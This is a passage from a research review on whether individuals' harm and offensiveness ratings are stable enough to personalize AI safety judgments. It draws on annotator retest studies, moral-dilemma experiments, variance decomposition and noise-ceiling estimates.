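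### What a single setting misses

A user who is strict about self-harm and relaxed about swearing could be about as strict on average as everyone else, so a single strictness setting would give them the consensus judgment on both subjects. Sap and colleagues found differences of this kind in how people reacted to vulgar and anti-Black posts. In the invented example, the general leaning makes up only 150 of the 330 points of stable individual variance, or 45%.

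In a second version of their model, Homan and colleagues let raters differ in how strongly they responded to the degree of harm, as well as in their baseline. Experts had classified some of the conversations by degree of harm, from benign to extreme. The change improved predictions only slightly, raising the share of variance explained from 0.550 to 0.552. Knowing how sharply a person distinguishes mild from extreme harm therefore seems to add little to knowing how strict they are. The result doesn't show whether people differ in their reactions to particular subjects, which is what the objection is about.

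Supporters of the intermediate view can reply by giving each user several settings, one for each topic or value. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) does this for eight social groups. It fits a separate item response model to the posts that mention each group, so every participant gets eight scores for their tendency to see hate speech.

How much this helps depends on whether personal patterns follow topics. Suppose that, of the 180 points of personal pattern in the invented example, 60 apply to whole topics and 120 to single items. A profile by topic could then capture 210 of the 330 points of stable individual variance, or 64%. Partial pooling works here too, except that the estimate for a topic starts at the user's general leaning instead of the consensus:

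weight for a topic = 60 / (60 + 370/n)

Here n is the number of items the user has rated on that topic, and 370 is the sum of the 120 for single items and the residual of 250. The formula has no term for the day's mood because mood affects all topics alike. Suppose the lenient user from the table scored five self-harm requests an average of 30 points higher than their usual gap from the consensus would suggest. With a weight of 0.45, the system would raise its estimate for self-harm by about 13 points, from −17 to −4.

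Reaching a weight of 0.80 takes 25 ratings on each topic. For eight topics, that is 200 ratings, eight times as many as the general leaning requires.

Existing data on people are too limited for this. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) took 4,276 raters in the Measuring Hate Speech data who had rated comments about both Black people and white people, and estimated each rater's severity separately for the two groups of comments. For the median Black rater, the odds of choosing a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high for comments about Black people as for comments about white people. For the median white rater, the ratio was 0.97.

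Both groups varied widely, and for most individuals the difference between the two kinds of comments was not statistically significant. On average, each of these raters had judged at most about six such comments. In the invented example, three ratings on each of two topics would give a reliability of 0.33 for the difference between the topics. The study is good evidence that groups react differently to certain topics, but it does not provide a usable profile of any one rater.

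Differences between topics are easier to detect with far more ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol had each of nine language models rate up to 5,990 comments about 14 identity groups. In 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group, the model's severity differed significantly from its usual level. All nine models judged comments about Muslims more severely than usual, and most judged comments about gay people less severely. A single severity level was clearly not enough to describe each model, though the same may not be true of people.

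A profile can also reflect the aspects of harm that a person cares about. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, one psychiatrist gave 332 of 360 replies the same low score, applying a personal standard for how clearly a reply stated the limits of an AI. A separate setting for that quality would capture the standard without applying it to unrelated judgments, as an overall setting would.

Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, identified possible aspects of hate speech. They drew on legal and academic definitions and on interviews, and had experts sort the results into categories. They then wrote 39 statements about matters such as threats of violence, insults to human dignity and slander. In a survey of 170 people, answers were related to the raters' age and personality. But the survey used only one hateful post and one neutral one, so a high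 score for violence on the hateful post could mean that the rater was sensitive to violence in general or that they saw a threat in that post that others missed.

Narrower topics would capture more of how a person's judgments vary, since someone may be relaxed about jokes in general but not about jokes on suicide. They would also leave fewer ratings for each topic. If every request were its own topic, the system could learn a user's view only by asking about the same request again on another day.

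## Whether people give the same answer twice

Language processing researchers seldom ask annotators to rate the same item twice. A 2025 review by Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers in which they did, more than half of them on machine translation and only one on abusive language. Where the timing is known, annotators mostly gave both ratings in the same session. In interviews for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), very few participants reported measuring whether annotators agreed with themselves. Researchers still have no agreed rule for how long to wait between the two ratings.

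### Hate speech judged twice

For *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023), Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran recruited 30 native German speakers whose second language was English. The participants labeled 96 texts, half in German and half in English, as hateful or not hateful, with only a one-sentence definition and two examples as guidance. They judged the same texts again two to eight weeks later. Twenty-eight people completed both rounds, and the analysis covers the 22 who also labeled every clear-cut check item correctly.

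On average, these raters repeated their earlier answer on 74.5% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.49. Two different raters gave the same answer on 64.2%. A rater's earlier answer therefore predicted their next one better than another person's answer did, but only by about ten percentage points.

The most consistent rater repeated 91.6% of their answers and the least consistent only 20%. Indecision is a poor explanation for the lower figure, because someone who tossed a coin for every text would repeat about half of their answers and almost never fewer than a third. This rater must have reversed most answers systematically. Abercrombie and colleagues shuffled the order of the two answer options, so the rater may have confused them for much of one round, in which case their real consistency was closer to 80%. But the rater also labeled the check items correctly in both rounds, which is unlikely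 for someone who had confused the options.

A drastic change in strictness would fit both facts. If the rater called 90% of the texts hateful in one round and only the worst 10% in the other, the two sets of answers would match on 20% of texts, and blatant hate speech would get the right label both times. Whatever the cause, excluding this one rater raises the average to about 77% and lowers the standard deviation between raters from 15.7 points to about 10.

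The majority vote of the 22 raters was more stable than individual raters' answers, and was the same both times on 88.4% of the texts. However, it matched the texts' existing labels from an older dataset on only 71.7%, so a panel's majority vote can be fairly stable over time and still differ from another panel's.

Abercrombie and colleagues also tested whether judgments change when the language does. Raters saw half of the texts again in the same language and half in the other. They repeated 76.9% of their answers across languages and 72.3% within one language, although 8 of the 22 raters showed the opposite pattern. The researchers had expected more changed answers across languages, because bilingual people tend to find swearwords weaker in their second language and sometimes take different moral positions in it.

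Translation is unlikely to make people more consistent. The analysis treats the change of language as a property of each text, which suggests that the same texts changed language for every rater. Those texts may have been clearer than the rest. Any effect of language was also small compared with how inconsistent people were when nothing changed.

### Items on which people disagree

In their 2025 study, Abercrombie and colleagues compared labeling offensive language with three other labeling tasks. For each task, they chose 50 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Sixteen English speakers in the United States completed all four tasks twice, two weeks apart.

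| Task | Agreement with oneself | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |

Raters changed their answers about whether one sentence follows from another as often as they did about offensiveness, even though the first question has little to do with anyone's values. Some inconsistency in harm ratings is therefore probably the same inconsistency found in any difficult judgment.

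The raters in this study also differed little in consistency. Across all four tasks, the least consistent rater repeated 67.5% of their answers and the most consistent repeated 81.5%. The standard deviation between raters was 4.3 percentage points, compared with about 3 expected from chance alone. Nearly everyone changed about a quarter of their answers, so a developer could not have solved the problem of inconsistency by removing a few careless raters.

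Abercrombie and colleagues used these data to try out their proposed "reliability-stability matrix," which combines the two kinds of agreement. The percentages below are shares of the 50 items about offensive language.

| | Raters disagree with one another | Raters agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Raters repeat their own answers | Varied perspectives (18%) | Straightforward item (38%) |
| Raters change their own answers | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor labeling (30%) | Systematic errors, or a change in society's values (14%) |

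Only the top left cell, where people hold different views and keep them, clearly favors personalization. It contains nine of the 50 items, even though Abercrombie and colleagues picked items on which people disagree. Fifteen items fall in the cell below it, where a model that followed each user's first answer would often be following one the user would not keep.

These shares are rough. With 16 raters, one changed answer moves an item's stability by about six points, so chance will put some items in the wrong cell. The mismatch between the experts' sorting and the matrix is weak evidence against the matrix, because the experts agreed little with each other. When they classified the offensive-language items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their kappa was just 0.26.

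### Trained annotators

Annotators with more training and supervision give the same answer twice far more often. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran compare the kappa of 0.49 in their own study with the 0.89 that experts reached in an earlier study of abusive language.

*Retweet communities reveal the main sources of hate speech* (Evkoski, Pelicon and colleagues, 2021) has a much larger set of repeated labels. Ten trained annotators labeled 60,000 Slovenian tweets on a four-step scale from acceptable to violent. Every tweet got two labels, and for about one in ten, both came from the same person. For *ToxiFrench* (2025), a collection of French comments, one annotator labeled 500 comments twice for toxicity, and a second annotator checked them.

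| Study | Who gave repeated labels | Agreement with oneself | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023 | 22 crowdworkers | 74.5% | 64.2% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues, 2025 | 16 crowdworkers | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Evkoski and colleagues | 10 trained annotators | 88% | 79% |
| *ToxiFrench* | 1 main annotator | 97–98% | 90% |

Part of the difference arises because most tweets are harmless, and people can easily label a harmless tweet the same way twice. But the Slovenian annotators also did better on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and can also account for how far apart two labels are. Their alpha was 0.79 with themselves and 0.60 with one another. Some of the repeats may also have come soon enough for the annotators to remember their first label.

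Training probably explains much of the rest. Trained annotators have guidelines and practice, so they can apply a rule where a crowdworker has to rely on an impression. Their results show that labels can be stable. But an annotator who consistently applies someone else's guidelines may have no settled opinion of their own, and personalization depends on the user's opinion.

Practice can also change how people rate. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored the subjectivity of a set of texts a second time. Their second scores correlated only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first scores, but 0.68 with each other. In the first round, no two annotators' scores had correlated above 0.24. Perhaps the two had learned to use the scale in the same way. If something similar happens with harm ratings, a user's earliest ratings may be the least informative, although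 a personalized system has to begin with them.

### How often a rater gives their usual answer

A repeat rate of 74.5% does not mean that raters depart from their usual view a quarter of the time. Suppose that a rater has a usual label for each text and gives it with probability p on any occasion. Two answers match if the rater gives the usual label both times or the other label both times:

repeat rate = p² + (1 − p)²

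Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2 × repeat rate − 1)) / 2

A repeat rate of 0.745 gives p = 0.85, meaning that the rater gives the usual label 85% of the time and the other label 15% of the time. Two answers differ 25.5% of the time, which is more than 15% because either answer can be the exception.

The results are fairly encouraging for personalization. A model that copied one of a rater's earlier answers would match their next answer 74.5% of the time. A model that used the majority of the rater's answers from three separate days would identify their usual label 94% of the time and match their next answer about 81% of the time. A model that was always given the correct usual label would match the next answer 85% of the time.

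But the calculation assumes that raters are equally sure about every text. As with Converse's interviews, a mixture of firm views and guesses could produce the same repeat rate. This would happen if a rater had a fixed view on 49% of the texts and answered the rest by coin toss, and even a perfect model would then match only 74.5% of the rater's next answers.

The truth is probably between the two. In the 2023 study, raters agreed more with themselves on the texts where they also agreed more with one another (a correlation of 0.62). They were clearly surer about some texts than others, so 85% is an upper limit.

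### Moral choices over ten sessions

Distinguishing a moderate leaning from a mixture of firm views and guesses requires asking the same question many times. No study of harm ratings has done this often enough, but in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people a different moral question, which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two experiments, whose analysis included 52 people, six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

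Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's choices that went to the patient they chose more often. This corresponds to p in the calculation above, but it runs a little high when people are unsure. Someone who chose by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average rather than 50%, because one patient would usually come up more often by chance.

Average stability was at least 99% on the three pairs where almost everyone favored the same patient, and between 86% and 88% on the three controversial pairs. Boerstler and colleagues summarize the instability on controversial cases as 10–18%, though the averages they list for single cases range from 10% to 14%.

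These figures look much better than the 25% of changed answers in the hate-speech study partly because they count departures from a person's usual answer, not differences between two answers. With the spread between people that Boerstler and colleagues found, a person's two answers to the same controversial pair would differ about 20% of the time. Judgments about kidneys and hate speech are thus about equally unstable when the cases are hard.

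Individual stability on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 14 points. If everyone had leaned equally strongly toward one patient, chance would have produced a standard deviation of only about 8 to 11 points. So some people had a firm view on a case while others were close to guessing, much as Converse supposed about political questions.

People seem to have changed their answers because the patients were hard to choose between, not because they rushed. On the controversial pairs, they took an average of 11 to 14 seconds when they departed from their usual choice, compared with 9 or 10 when they kept to it. They also changed more often when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients almost equally.

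In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with many more people and analyzed the 404 who completed at least three sessions. Depending on the pair of patients, 6–20% of choices differed from the person's usual choice. Recent retests of toxicity or safety ratings seem to have included far fewer people.

The larger study also found signs of gradual change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions. The further apart two sessions were, the less the predictions matched, although the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). Some people came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them or become tired, and their choices alone cannot show which.

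### Small shifts and reversals

People can change their rating on a scale without changing which side they take. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether someone should cause one death to save five lives in each of six dilemmas. Participants rated the same dilemmas again about a week later, with the characters renamed to make the stories harder to recognize.

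On average, 49% of the ratings shifted, typically by about two points. Only 14% reversed, meaning they crossed the middle of the scale, but those moved by an average of 3.6 points. As in the 2025 study of labeling, inconsistency was spread across most of the group. Nearly everyone changed at least one rating, and more than half reversed at least one.

The correlation between people's first and second ratings of the same dilemma averaged 0.66. Because it was calculated separately for each dilemma, it doesn't reflect some dilemmas being worse than others for everybody. About two-thirds of the variance between people on a given dilemma was therefore stable over a week, compared with 55% in the invented example for harm ratings.

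A correlation can be low even when few people change their answers. The organ transplant dilemma had the fewest shifts (30%) and the fewest reversals (8%), but its correlation was only 0.61. This is probably because most people gave it similar ratings, so even a few changes could alter how people ranked relative to one another. Any retest of harm ratings should therefore report both the correlation and how often people changed their answers.

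Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also checked whether people had changed their minds for a reason. Most of the changes probably did not come from reconsidering the dilemmas. The researchers brought back 241 participants for a third round, assuming that a reasoned change would last, but people who had reversed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely than others to reverse one between the second and third. Only 16% of participants reported changing their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and those participants made less than a fifth of the changes.

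Attitudes toward general issues, such as same-sex marriage, are often steadier than this. People also tend to keep an attitude longer if they see it as a moral matter, though the effect is small and varies between issues. This is some evidence that harm ratings rest on lasting values. But someone who has always opposed racism can still be unsure whether a particular joke is racist.

### Strong and slight preferences

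Raters may be able to tell which of their judgments they will repeat. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one reply drew on personal information about the participant and the other did not. They marked one reply as much better or slightly better, or rated the two about the same. In the ten-person retest mentioned earlier, participants judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their first answers.

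They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of cases: 73.9% if they had originally found it much better (34 of 46) and 58.6% if they had found it only slightly better (17 of 29). The measure is strict, because a person who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as having changed. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance in a sample this small, but it would be expected if slight preferences are close decisions, as with the kidney patients.

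If larger studies confirm the difference, a developer could ask users how sure they are and give more weight to their strong judgments. That would take much less effort than asking every question twice. But even the strong preferences changed about a quarter of the time after only three days.

### What could make these figures too high or too low

The studies of harm ratings are small. The 2023 study had 22 raters, and the margin of error around its 74.5% is about seven points in either direction. Abercrombie and colleagues also lost almost half of their raters in the 2025 study, and only 404 of the 1,410 participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues passed the attention checks and completed three sessions. The people who remain are probably more conscientious than the others, so ordinary users may be less consistent.

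Memory also raises the consistency figures. Someone who recognizes a text may repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent, even if they now think differently. In two older studies that varied the interval, one on translation and one on sentiment, people became less consistent as the interval grew. In the 2023 study, consistency did not decline further between two and eight weeks, though there were few raters at the longer intervals. None of this shows how stable a user's judgments of harm would be over a year, and a personal profile could easily be in use that long.

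Inattention, by contrast, makes people look less settled than they are, but it could not easily explain all the changes. If every rater in the 2023 study had a fixed view of every text, they would have had to answer at random on 30% of the texts in each round to end up repeating their answers 74.5% of the time. That is a lot for people who passed every attention check. Lapses may still explain part of the inconsistency, and a user with a real reason to care about the result might have fewer of them than a paid rater.

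The choice of items probably matters most. The 2025 study used only items that had divided earlier annotators. In the kidney experiments, the same people were almost perfectly consistent on easy cases and much less consistent on hard ones. A user's judgments of harm would surely repeat more than 75% of the time across everything they ask a model in a normal week. But a personalized model and a consensus model would behave the same way on the many requests that nearly everyone judges alike.

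## How much of the stable variation belongs to the individual

A rater who calls a death threat hateful today and again in two weeks is consistent, but almost anyone else would give the same two answers. A user's earlier answer helps personalize a model only if it predicts that user's next answer better than other people's answers do. The individual's share of the stable variation is therefore how much more raters agree with their own earlier answers than with each other's.

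### Subtracting one kind of agreement from the other

Two people's ratings of a text share only the item term, while one person's repeated ratings also share the general leaning and the personal pattern. If both kinds of agreement take the form of correlations, subtraction divides the variance into three parts:

shared part = agreement between raters

individual part = agreement with oneself − agreement between raters

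unstable part = 1 − agreement with oneself

In the 2023 study of hate speech by Abercrombie and colleagues, crowdworkers' average kappa was 0.29 with one another and 0.49 with themselves when they labeled the same items again. With only two labels, kappa behaves much like a correlation, so about 29% of the variance was shared across workers, 20% was stable but individual (the difference between the two kappas), and 51% was unstable.

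The individual and unstable parts together (0.71) make up the differences between people who judge the same text. Only 28% of those differences (0.20/0.71) would remain if the same people judged the text on another occasion. In the invented example the figure was 55%, so the best prediction for a user who gave 20 to a request with a consensus score of 62 was 39. At 28%, the best prediction would be about 50.

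The same subtraction works for two of the other studies in the previous section.

| Raters | Shared | Individual | Unstable | Share of the differences between raters that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, 2023 study | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 28% |
| Crowdworkers, 2025 study of offensive language | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 19% |
| Trained annotators of Slovenian tweets | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 48% |

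For the 2025 study, the starting point is percentages: raters matched themselves on 74.4% of texts and one another on 68.3%. The first three figures in that row assume that raters called about half the texts offensive, which puts chance agreement at 50%. The last figure doesn't need this assumption, because chance agreement cancels out if it is the same for both comparisons:

lasting share = (74.4 − 68.3) / (100 − 68.3) = 19%

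Stable individual variation is about as large among the trained annotators as among the crowdworkers in 2023, but the trained annotators' ratings fluctuate much less, so nearly half of the differences between them persist. Some of those differences may be about how to interpret the guidelines.

The lasting individual part of the variation also doesn't have to come from people's values. The same formula gives 34% for the 2025 study's question of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 19% for offensiveness. People probably have steady habits about how strictly they read "follows from," and they may have similar habits with "offensive."

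### Why these figures are rough

The small number of raters is the main problem. The 74.5% repeat rate in the 2023 study has a margin of error of seven points, equivalent to about 0.14 in kappa, so the individual part could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.34.

The kappa of 0.49 also combines two conditions, because half of the texts were repeated in the other language. Kappa was 0.44 for texts repeated in the same language, which leaves an individual part of 0.15, and 0.53 for texts repeated in the other language, which leaves 0.24. The difference is probably due to which texts were in each half.

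The subtraction may also miss part of the general leaning. When kappa compares one rater's two rounds, it calculates chance agreement from how often that rater says "hateful," so being strict both times does not by itself raise kappa. If the 0.49 is an average of such individual kappas, it describes only the variance left after general leanings are removed. If general leanings make up 10% of the total variance, the unstable part is 0.51 × 0.90 = 0.46, and the individual part rises from 0.20 to 0.25, of which 0.10 is general leaning and 0.15 is personal pattern. The personal pattern would reach 0.20 only if all raters were equally strict.

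The shared part depends on who the raters are and what instructions they get. The two annotators who first labeled these texts for an older dataset reported almost perfect agreement. Abercrombie and colleagues gave the 22 crowdworkers minimal guidance so that personal views could emerge. More detailed instructions would probably have increased the shared part and reduced the individual part.

The stability of the majority vote gives some support to the division into three parts. If that division is right, the average answers of 22 raters should correlate at about 0.93 between the two rounds. That corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.76 for yes-or-no majority verdicts, and the observed kappa was 0.77. This match mainly confirms the shared part, though, because individual views largely cancel out when the answers of 22 people are averaged.

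A developer would also want to know which texts bring out individual views, in order to personalize only on those. On such texts, raters would tend to agree with their own earlier judgments but not with each other. Abercrombie and colleagues tested whether features such as length, quotations, political terms or offensive words predicted either kind of agreement, and found no strong predictors. Texts that mentioned an identity group had slightly higher agreement of both kinds, which suggests that they were clearer, not that they brought out more individual views. With 96 texts, the study could have missed all but large effects.

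### Ratings of racism in three rounds

*Analytic Racecraft* (Martinez, 2024), which used more raters and a finer scale, found that a larger part of the stable variation belonged to the individual. It analyzed ratings of how racist anti-immigrant tweets were, from three studies with 1,211 participants in total. *Is psychology getting race wrong?* (Dolan, 2025) describes the design. The tweets were about the border wall and travel ban of Donald Trump's first term, and they ranged from calls for violence to coded political language. Black, Latino and white participants in the United States scored each tweet from 1 (not at all racist) to 9 (extremely racist). They scored the same tweets in three separate blocks, so the analysis could separate personal patterns from the residual.

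Within each racial group, disagreement (the variance due to raters and to their reactions to particular tweets) was much larger than agreement (the variance due to the tweets). Among the crowdworkers who labeled hate speech, agreement was larger, at 0.29 compared with 0.20 for disagreement.

White participants gave lower scores on average than Black and Latino participants did. Yet people disagreed about as much within each group as across the whole sample, so the averages did not reflect a view shared by a group's members. For example, suppose two equally large groups have average scores of 6 and 7, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 2. Group membership would account for about 6% of the variance in scores, and a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other about 64% of the time. A system that set a user's threshold by race would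 be wrong about many users.

Dolan reports that much of the disagreement came from individuals ranking the tweets differently. Two people could have similar average scores while one found the wall tweets worse and the other found the travel-ban tweets worse. This is evidence that people differ in more than how strict they are. People mostly agreed that more aggressive tweets were more racist. Political ideology, support for social hierarchy and beliefs about the causes of racial inequality explained part of the disagreement.

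The design makes people look steadier than they probably are. The first study recruited 368 people and dropped those whose repeated ratings were unreliable, which left 306. That is reasonable for studying people who have a view, but a product would have to serve the other 17% too. If the unstable part were 20% of the variance for the people who were kept and 80% for those who were dropped, it would be about 30% for the whole sample.

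People also seem to have given the three ratings close together, as blocks of one task, so memory and the day's mood could have made the ratings more alike. The results therefore show that people had distinct reactions they could reproduce after a short interval, but not whether those reactions would last for weeks.

The choice of tweets could have biased the result in either direction. The tweets ranged from coded language to calls for violence, which made it easier for people to agree about which were worse. But they were all hostile to immigrants, and including harmless tweets would have produced more agreement. Immigration also divides Americans politically, so people may have firmer and more varied views about it than about most requests to an AI model.

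### How many raters, items and repeats are needed

Researchers have tested this kind of variance analysis on judgments of beauty, using images for which they could predict the result. In one experiment, 124 people each rated 50 images on a seven-point scale, twice in a row. Each person saw only one type of image: faces, unfamiliar three-dimensional objects, or grids of random colored squares.

| Images | Correlation with one's own earlier ratings | Correlation between raters | Difference |
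|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Random color patterns | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

These correlations leave out each person's general leaning, so the last column estimates the personal pattern alone. People's preferences among the faces were partly shared and partly personal. They had repeatable preferences among the objects, but nobody else shared them. They had hardly any preferences among the random patterns. The variance analysis distinguished the three cases correctly.

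It also found a sizable person term for the random patterns, meaning that some people gave higher scores than others across the whole set, even though hardly anyone could repeat their rating of a particular pattern. A rater can therefore have a measurable tendency to score high or low without having any real view of the items.

How much of the stable variation belongs to the individual depends on the question as well as the items. People agreed very closely about which of the unfamiliar objects looked dangerous, but not at all about which were beautiful. Results about beauty therefore may not apply to harm. The difference also suggests that people may agree more about whether an answer could injure someone than about whether a joke is offensive.

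The researchers simulated more than 350,000 sets of ratings to find out how much data such an analysis needs. The estimates generally became reasonably precise at about 60 raters and 30 items, and adding more of either helped less after that. Having too few items was an especially serious problem. Estimates of raters' agreement with themselves were no more precise with 100 raters and ten items than with 20 raters and 20 items. Estimates of the personal pattern, however, improved more with extra raters than with extra items.

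Two rounds of ratings were too few for a stable estimate. In another experiment, students rated the same faces or objects ten times. Excluding raters' general tendency to score high or low, shared taste in faces made up between 39% and 62% of the stable variance, depending on which two rounds were analyzed. An analyst with only two rounds could therefore have concluded that taste in faces is mostly shared or that it is mostly personal. The estimates settled after about six rounds. Six is a lot to ask of participants, so the practical advice is to collect more than two and report the uncertainty.

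The two retests of offensive-language ratings by Abercrombie and colleagues don't meet this standard because they had too few raters and only two rounds, though they had enough texts. Martinez's first study had enough raters and three rounds, but apparently no long interval between rounds.

A suitable study of harm ratings would not need an enormous amount of data. If 60 people each rated 30 requests three times, they would produce 5,400 ratings, or 90 per person. The PluriHarms dataset contains 15,000 ratings, but nobody rated the same item twice. It would be harder to get the same people to return on separate days, which is essential because the simulations assume that a person's average score stays the same from round to round. A study of personalization would have to check that assumption, among other things.

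### What single ratings can and cannot show

DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, is an extreme case of a dataset with many raters, none of whom rated the same item twice. One part has 350 conversations with 123 ratings each, and the other has 990 conversations with about 73 ratings each.

This many ratings show precisely how a population divides. If 37 of 123 raters (30%) call a conversation unsafe, another panel of the same size from the same population would probably divide similarly. The ratings can also show whether men and women, or younger and older people, divide differently. And if someone rates many conversations, an analyst can see whether that person is stricter than others across all of them or mainly on those about a certain subject.

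But DICES can't show whether the same 37 people would object again. Asking 20 of the original raters again would help answer that, while adding 100 new raters would not.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, used DICES and two other datasets to ask how much disagreement belongs to identifiable groups of raters. They measured polarization, which is high when ratings form separate clusters instead of spreading around one typical answer:

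polarization = largest rise in the number of ratings when moving away from the most common score / number of ratings at the most common score

A value of 0 means the ratings have a single peak, and 1 means they have a second peak as high as the first. If a comment is polarized overall but women's ratings have one peak and men's have another, gender explains the polarization. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also looked for any group of at least three raters whose ratings had a single peak, whether or not its members shared a known trait. Where no such group existed, they called the remaining polarization "inherent."

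Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found inherent polarization in two datasets where most comments had only five or six ratings, but none in DICES. Suppose five people score a comment 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. No three of them gave the same or neighboring scores, so every possible group is still polarized. They suggest that a group with a common view may exist in the population but be missing from such a small panel.

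The result is weak evidence about individuals, however, because it depends largely on the number of ratings. When 11 people use a five-point scale, at least three of them must choose the same score, and those three form a group without polarization. With 73 or 123 ratings for each conversation, DICES was bound to show no inherent polarization, regardless of how stable its raters' judgments were. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also found none when they drew smaller panels from DICES, which they attribute to its milder content.

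Even when a group explains the polarization, its members may have little lasting in common. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos give the example of raters who are less strict because they have had lunch. Those raters would be a valid group for this analysis, but the group would have different members the next day.

If men find one comment toxic and women find another toxic, pooling the ratings of the two comments makes both groups look the same and hides their disagreement. Averaging all of a user's ratings can hide personal patterns in the same way.

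Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also introduced a score for how much a group contributes to polarization. They report that race and gender matter in several of the datasets, and that about 20 raters per comment are enough for a fairly reliable estimate. The direction of these effects is unclear because their formula and their explanation of it differ. In the formula, a positive score means that a group's members are more divided among themselves than random raters would be, but they explain it as disagreement with people outside the group.

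Disagreement can follow a clear pattern without being stable. Muhumuza and colleagues found that raters disagreed on 67.9% of offensive posts in HateXplain, compared with 35.5% of normal ones. But random one-step errors would produce a similar pattern, because "offensive" is the middle of three labels and an error from there could go in either direction.

Stronger evidence of personal patterns comes from cases where a rater's traits change their reaction to certain words, because a general leaning could not produce this effect. Maurer and colleagues looked for such effects in four datasets. In one set of Reddit comments, hateful words raised older raters' offensiveness scores more than younger raters' scores. In an international dataset of toxic comments, roughly 40% of the effects that passed their filter combined a rater trait with a type of word. One result suggests that women may react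 more strongly than men to slurs related to prostitution.

These effects varied greatly between datasets. The Reddit comments and a separate hate-speech dataset shared only one effect, the number of negative words, which is a property of the text alone. At least one apparent interaction was an accident of how the researchers assigned the texts. Comments with many misspellings or non-Latin characters happened to go to more Hindu raters, who tended to call them not hateful. A personalized model trained on such data could learn that Hindu users mind these comments less, even though the data don't support that conclusion.

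Maurer and colleagues analyzed another dataset in three separate samples. Only two rater characteristics independently predicted toxicity scores in every sample: whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether the rater thought it should be removed. Maurer and colleagues suggest that attitudes toward a specific comment may explain more than demographics do. However, raters gave these answers about the same comment they were scoring for toxicity. Someone who misread a joke as a threat would probably call it toxic and also want it removed, so the two answers would agree even if the rater would reverse both after reading it again.

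## How well models predict one person's judgments

A dataset can give evidence about stability even if nobody in it rated the same item twice. An analyst can fit a model to some of a person's ratings and test how well it predicts the rest. Lapses of attention and random answers follow no pattern, so no model can predict them. If the model reliably predicts the person's ratings better than the consensus does, as happened on PluriHarms, the person was consistent in some way. A model that does no better than the consensus is harder to interpret, because the person's departures from the consensus may be noise, or the model may be too weak, or have too few ratings, to find the pattern in them.

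### The noise ceiling

Part of every rating is noise, so even a perfect model would make errors. The best result any predictor can reach is called the noise ceiling. In the invented example, 270 of the 900 points of variance are noise that changes from one occasion to the next, so no model can explain more than 630/900, or 0.70, of the variance. The table shows how much of that 0.70 each kind of knowledge provides. The last column assumes errors follow a bell curve.

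| What the predictor knows | Share of all variance | Share of departures from the consensus | Average error (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The consensus on each item | 0.33 | 0 | 19.5 |
| Also the person's general leaning | 0.50 | 0.25 | 16.9 |
| Also their leaning on each topic | 0.57 | 0.35 | 15.8 |
| Everything stable about their ratings | 0.70 | 0.55 | 13.1 |

The third row uses the earlier assumption that 60 of the 180 points of personal pattern apply to whole topics and 120 to single items. A model that predicts an unseen item cannot learn the part tied to single items, even though that part is stable. A result well below 0.55 is therefore weak evidence that a person's judgments are unstable.

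As with yes-or-no labels, a model that had learned only the stable part of a person's ratings would predict their new rating of an item better than their earlier rating of it does. In the example, the model would be off by 13.1 points on average, and the earlier rating by 18.5. The earlier rating would be only slightly better than the consensus, which is off by 19.5.

Most studies, like the one on PluriHarms, fit and test their models on ratings from a single sitting, so the models can learn how a person's mood that day affected their ratings. In the example, this raises the ceiling for predicting how a person departs from the consensus from 0.55 to 0.58. The increase is small only because the example assumes a small mood effect.

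### A ceiling from repeated toxicity labels

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimated a ceiling for labels of toxic comments. It used a dataset from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, of 1.8 million online comments, each labeled by 4 to 10 raters. The dataset includes 100,696 repeated labels from raters who labeled the same comment more than once.

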